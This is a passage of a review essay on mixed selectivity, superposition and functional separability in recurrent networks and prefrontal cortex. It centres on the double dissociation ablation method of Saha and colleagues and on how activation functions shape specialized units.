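Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity are harder to separate if mixed selectivity includes the linear kind. A unit that responds to two features shows at least linear mixed selectivity in any experiment that varies both, and a layer with more features than units must contain such a unit. This may be why Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, treat the two terms as different fields' names for the same thing.

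If a network has merely rotated its features, the right rotation gives each feature its own axis again, but no rotation can do this for features in superposition, because there are more features than axes. In that case, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. However, the review cites a 2026 result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random start scored nearly as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones.

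Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. The review describes 2015 calculations by Orhan and Ma in which neurons averaged their responses to two stimuli. This averaging made estimates of each stimulus less accurate, and the loss was larger than that from halving the neurons' gain or doubling their Fano factor. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman found that mixing made codes more reliable, but their neurons responded to conjunctions of features and did not average them.

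### Three levels of separation

A network's functions may be separable even if its units are not specialized. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Saha, Bergen and Khosla, tests for this with double dissociation, a method from neuropsychology. If damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the opposite, the two abilities rely on separable mechanisms. In a network, the damaged part need not be a set of units.

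Suppose a network uses signal a for one task and signal b for another, and carries them in two units:

| Arrangement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | What separates the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | a | b | picking units |
| Rotated | (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 | rotating the axes |
| Skewed | a + b | b | subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 |

In the rotated arrangement, silencing either unit damages both signals, but a rotation gives each signal its own axis. In the skewed arrangement, the signals' directions are 45 degrees apart. A rotation preserves that angle, so separating the signals requires a general linear map, which can also stretch and shear.

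For a real network, Saha and colleagues multiply the list of unit responses h by a matrix Q to get z = Qh, then divide z into parts for task A and task B and a remainder. At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units. At the orthogonal level, it can rotate the axes. At the linear level, it can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the axes. Each level includes everything the previous one allows.

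The researchers keep the network's weights fixed and adjust Q until a linear readout of part A gives the right answers in task A and a readout of part B gives the right answers in task B. They then run an ablation test on new trials. At every time step, they set one part to zero, convert z back into unit responses and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on both tasks.

Their score, the double dissociation index, is

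DDI = max(0, smaller on-target drop − larger off-target drop).

An on-target drop is the loss of accuracy in the task whose part they removed, and an off-target drop is the loss in the other task. A high score therefore requires both removals to be harmful and selective. Saha and colleagues' networks trained on the motion-or-colour task of Mante and colleagues provide an example:

| Part removed | Accuracy for motion | Accuracy for colour |
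|---|---|---|
| none | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The on-target drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the off-target drops are 0.036 and 0.026. The score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is a large share of the roughly 0.37 a network would lose if it were reduced to guessing, since guessing gives the right answer half the time. Removing the remainder hurt both tasks about equally, so the two parts do not contain everything the network needs.

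### Two tasks that share little

Saha and colleagues also trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had used. They compared two tasks that have little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of rectification, and others used tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

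| Level | Score with softplus | Score with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks nearly had a separate group of units for each task. In the tanh networks, removing the units that varied most with one task damaged the other so much that the score was zero, and a search for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. In the same networks, the two functions were still partly separable after a rotation, and more so after a general linear map. This supports the hypothesis, which Saha and colleagues credit to *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024), that such networks have structure "not aligned to unit axes".

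Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. With softplus, however, the best linear map found scored 0.70, against 0.73 for the best rotation found. Either the search missed the best linear map or the difference is noise. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the search may have missed a separation that exists.

Tasks that share a computation did not separate. Saha and colleagues paired the comparison of two stimuli with each of two variants, one that inserts a delay between the stimuli and one that adds irrelevant stimuli and a context cue. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear map scored at most about 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. Judging motion and judging colour draw on different inputs, which may be why those functions could be separated. But in the motion-or-colour networks, which used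 tanh, the functions separated only with a general linear map. At the other two levels, the score stayed near zero whatever the size of the parts.

Regression, a common way of finding directions, may not find the ones that a network uses. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues used it to find one axis for motion and one for colour, as Mante and colleagues had done with the monkey recordings. The axes predicted each feature well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76) and were almost perpendicular, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Langdon and Engel had found a similar result for a decoder's direction in their networks. An axis that predicts a variable well in a prefrontal recording may likewise have little influence on the monkey's choice.

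### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible enough map might produce two parts that look independent in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this on ten motion-or-colour networks, for which the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps that stretched the axes by the same amounts but in random directions. The random maps scored about 0.001 on average, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. The separation therefore depends on the network's structure as well as on the map's flexibility.

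They also applied the three levels to large image networks, using photographs that an algorithm had redrawn in different artistic styles. One part had to capture the scene and the other the style. In Swin-Base, one of these networks, an image's nearest neighbours in the style part shared its style 1.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the scene part when Q could only reorder units. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. These tests are weaker evidence of separate functions than the ablations, because they measured which images ended up close together and not whether the network lost an ability when a part was removed.

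All of these searches used labels. Saha and colleagues had to name the two functions in advance and supply the correct answers or matched examples. The method can therefore find only divisions that someone already suspects. The result also depends on the size of the parts, the limit on stretching and the learning rate.

### What the activation function decides

Because softplus and tanh give different results, a designer can largely decide before training whether specialized units appear. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, found that the choice of activation function also changes how a network solves its task. They trained 100 recurrent networks with each of three activation functions (rectification, sigmoid and tanh) on a motion-or-colour task, then another 100 of each in which every unit could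 only excite or only inhibit others.

In the rectified and sigmoid networks, the context signal inhibited the irrelevant feature, as in the circuits of Langdon and Engel. In the tanh networks, it pushed the units for the irrelevant feature to the top of their activation curve, where further input had no effect. Most tanh units' preferences formed one large central cluster with a few outliers, while preferences in the other networks spread continuously along the arms of a cross. Some of these differences already existed in untrained networks, and training enlarged them. A resemblance between units and prefrontal neurons can therefore come partly from the activation function.

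The sigmoid levels off at high input just as tanh does, so levelling off cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike tanh's, the sigmoid's output never falls below zero, and neither does a firing rate. Zhou and Klindt prove that this limit can matter in a classifier with exactly as many units as underlying variables, when those variables are non-negative and usually small. If the units cannot go negative and training favours low activity, each unit carries one variable in the best solution. In simulations, units without the limit stayed mixed, although a linear map recovered the variables almost perfectly. With a different distribution of variables, the units stayed mixed even with the limit.

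Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of such alignment in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area. They reasoned that if neurons carry single variables, those with the clearest meaning in one monkey should have the closest counterparts in another. They compared 58 neurons from one monkey with 110 from another. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, depending on the direction of the comparison, and neither was significant. The theorem does not cover populations with more neurons than variables, so it probably does not apply to prefrontal cortex in a simple task.

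### From networks to the cortex

No comparable ablation exists for the prefrontal cortex. To remove a subspace there, an experimenter would have to record from a large population of neurons and repeatedly adjust each one's firing rate by a different amount during the trial. A lesion or a drug silences neighbouring cells whatever their role, and Asaad and colleagues found different kinds of cell interspersed in this area. The evidence for the shared colour and movement subspaces that Tafazoli and colleagues found in monkeys therefore consists of correlations between neural activity and the task.

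Saha and colleagues compare their image networks with the human brain only by predicting functional MRI signals. The style part predicted early visual areas better, and the scene part predicted higher visual areas better. This shows which features the activity in each area follows, but it cannot show that the cortex keeps two functions in separate subspaces.

### A proposal for a shared vocabulary

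Some of the dispute over mixed and specialized neurons comes from terminology. In 2025 Meenakshi Khosla, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues began a collaboration between researchers who had defended rival accounts of the neural code. At its public debate, Stefano Fusi and David Klindt argued that the geometry of population activity is enough, while Kanwisher and Khosla argued that the tuning of single neurons matters.

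In the August conference poster *GAC update*, Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) trace the apparent contradictions to four problems. Terms lack consistent working definitions, some terms describe single neurons while others describe populations, many properties depend on the variables the researcher chooses, and many frameworks have no test that could prove them wrong. They propose a definition for each framework, with signatures to look for in data and standard examples.

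Many disagreements over prefrontal cortex fit this diagnosis. The cell that fires before every rightward saccade counts as pure if the experimenter describes trials by direction, but mixed if the experimenter describes them by pairing. Cluster tests on recorded neurons examine single-cell tuning, so finding no clusters provides little evidence about whether functions occupy separate subspaces. The tanh networks have separable functions even though they have no specialized units.

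Agreeing on definitions will not settle whether it matters which neurons in a brain carry a function. *GAC update* treats many rival accounts as complementary, but two codes with the same geometry can differ in the wiring or energy they require. Saha and colleagues point out that a circuit that needs only one function can connect to fewer cells if dedicated neurons carry it. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends studying single neurons because biological details break the symmetry between possible axes. In the rotated pair of units, for example, the second unit's signal, (a − b)/√2, can be negative, so a neuron could carry it only with the kind of energy-consuming offset that Dorrell and colleagues describe.
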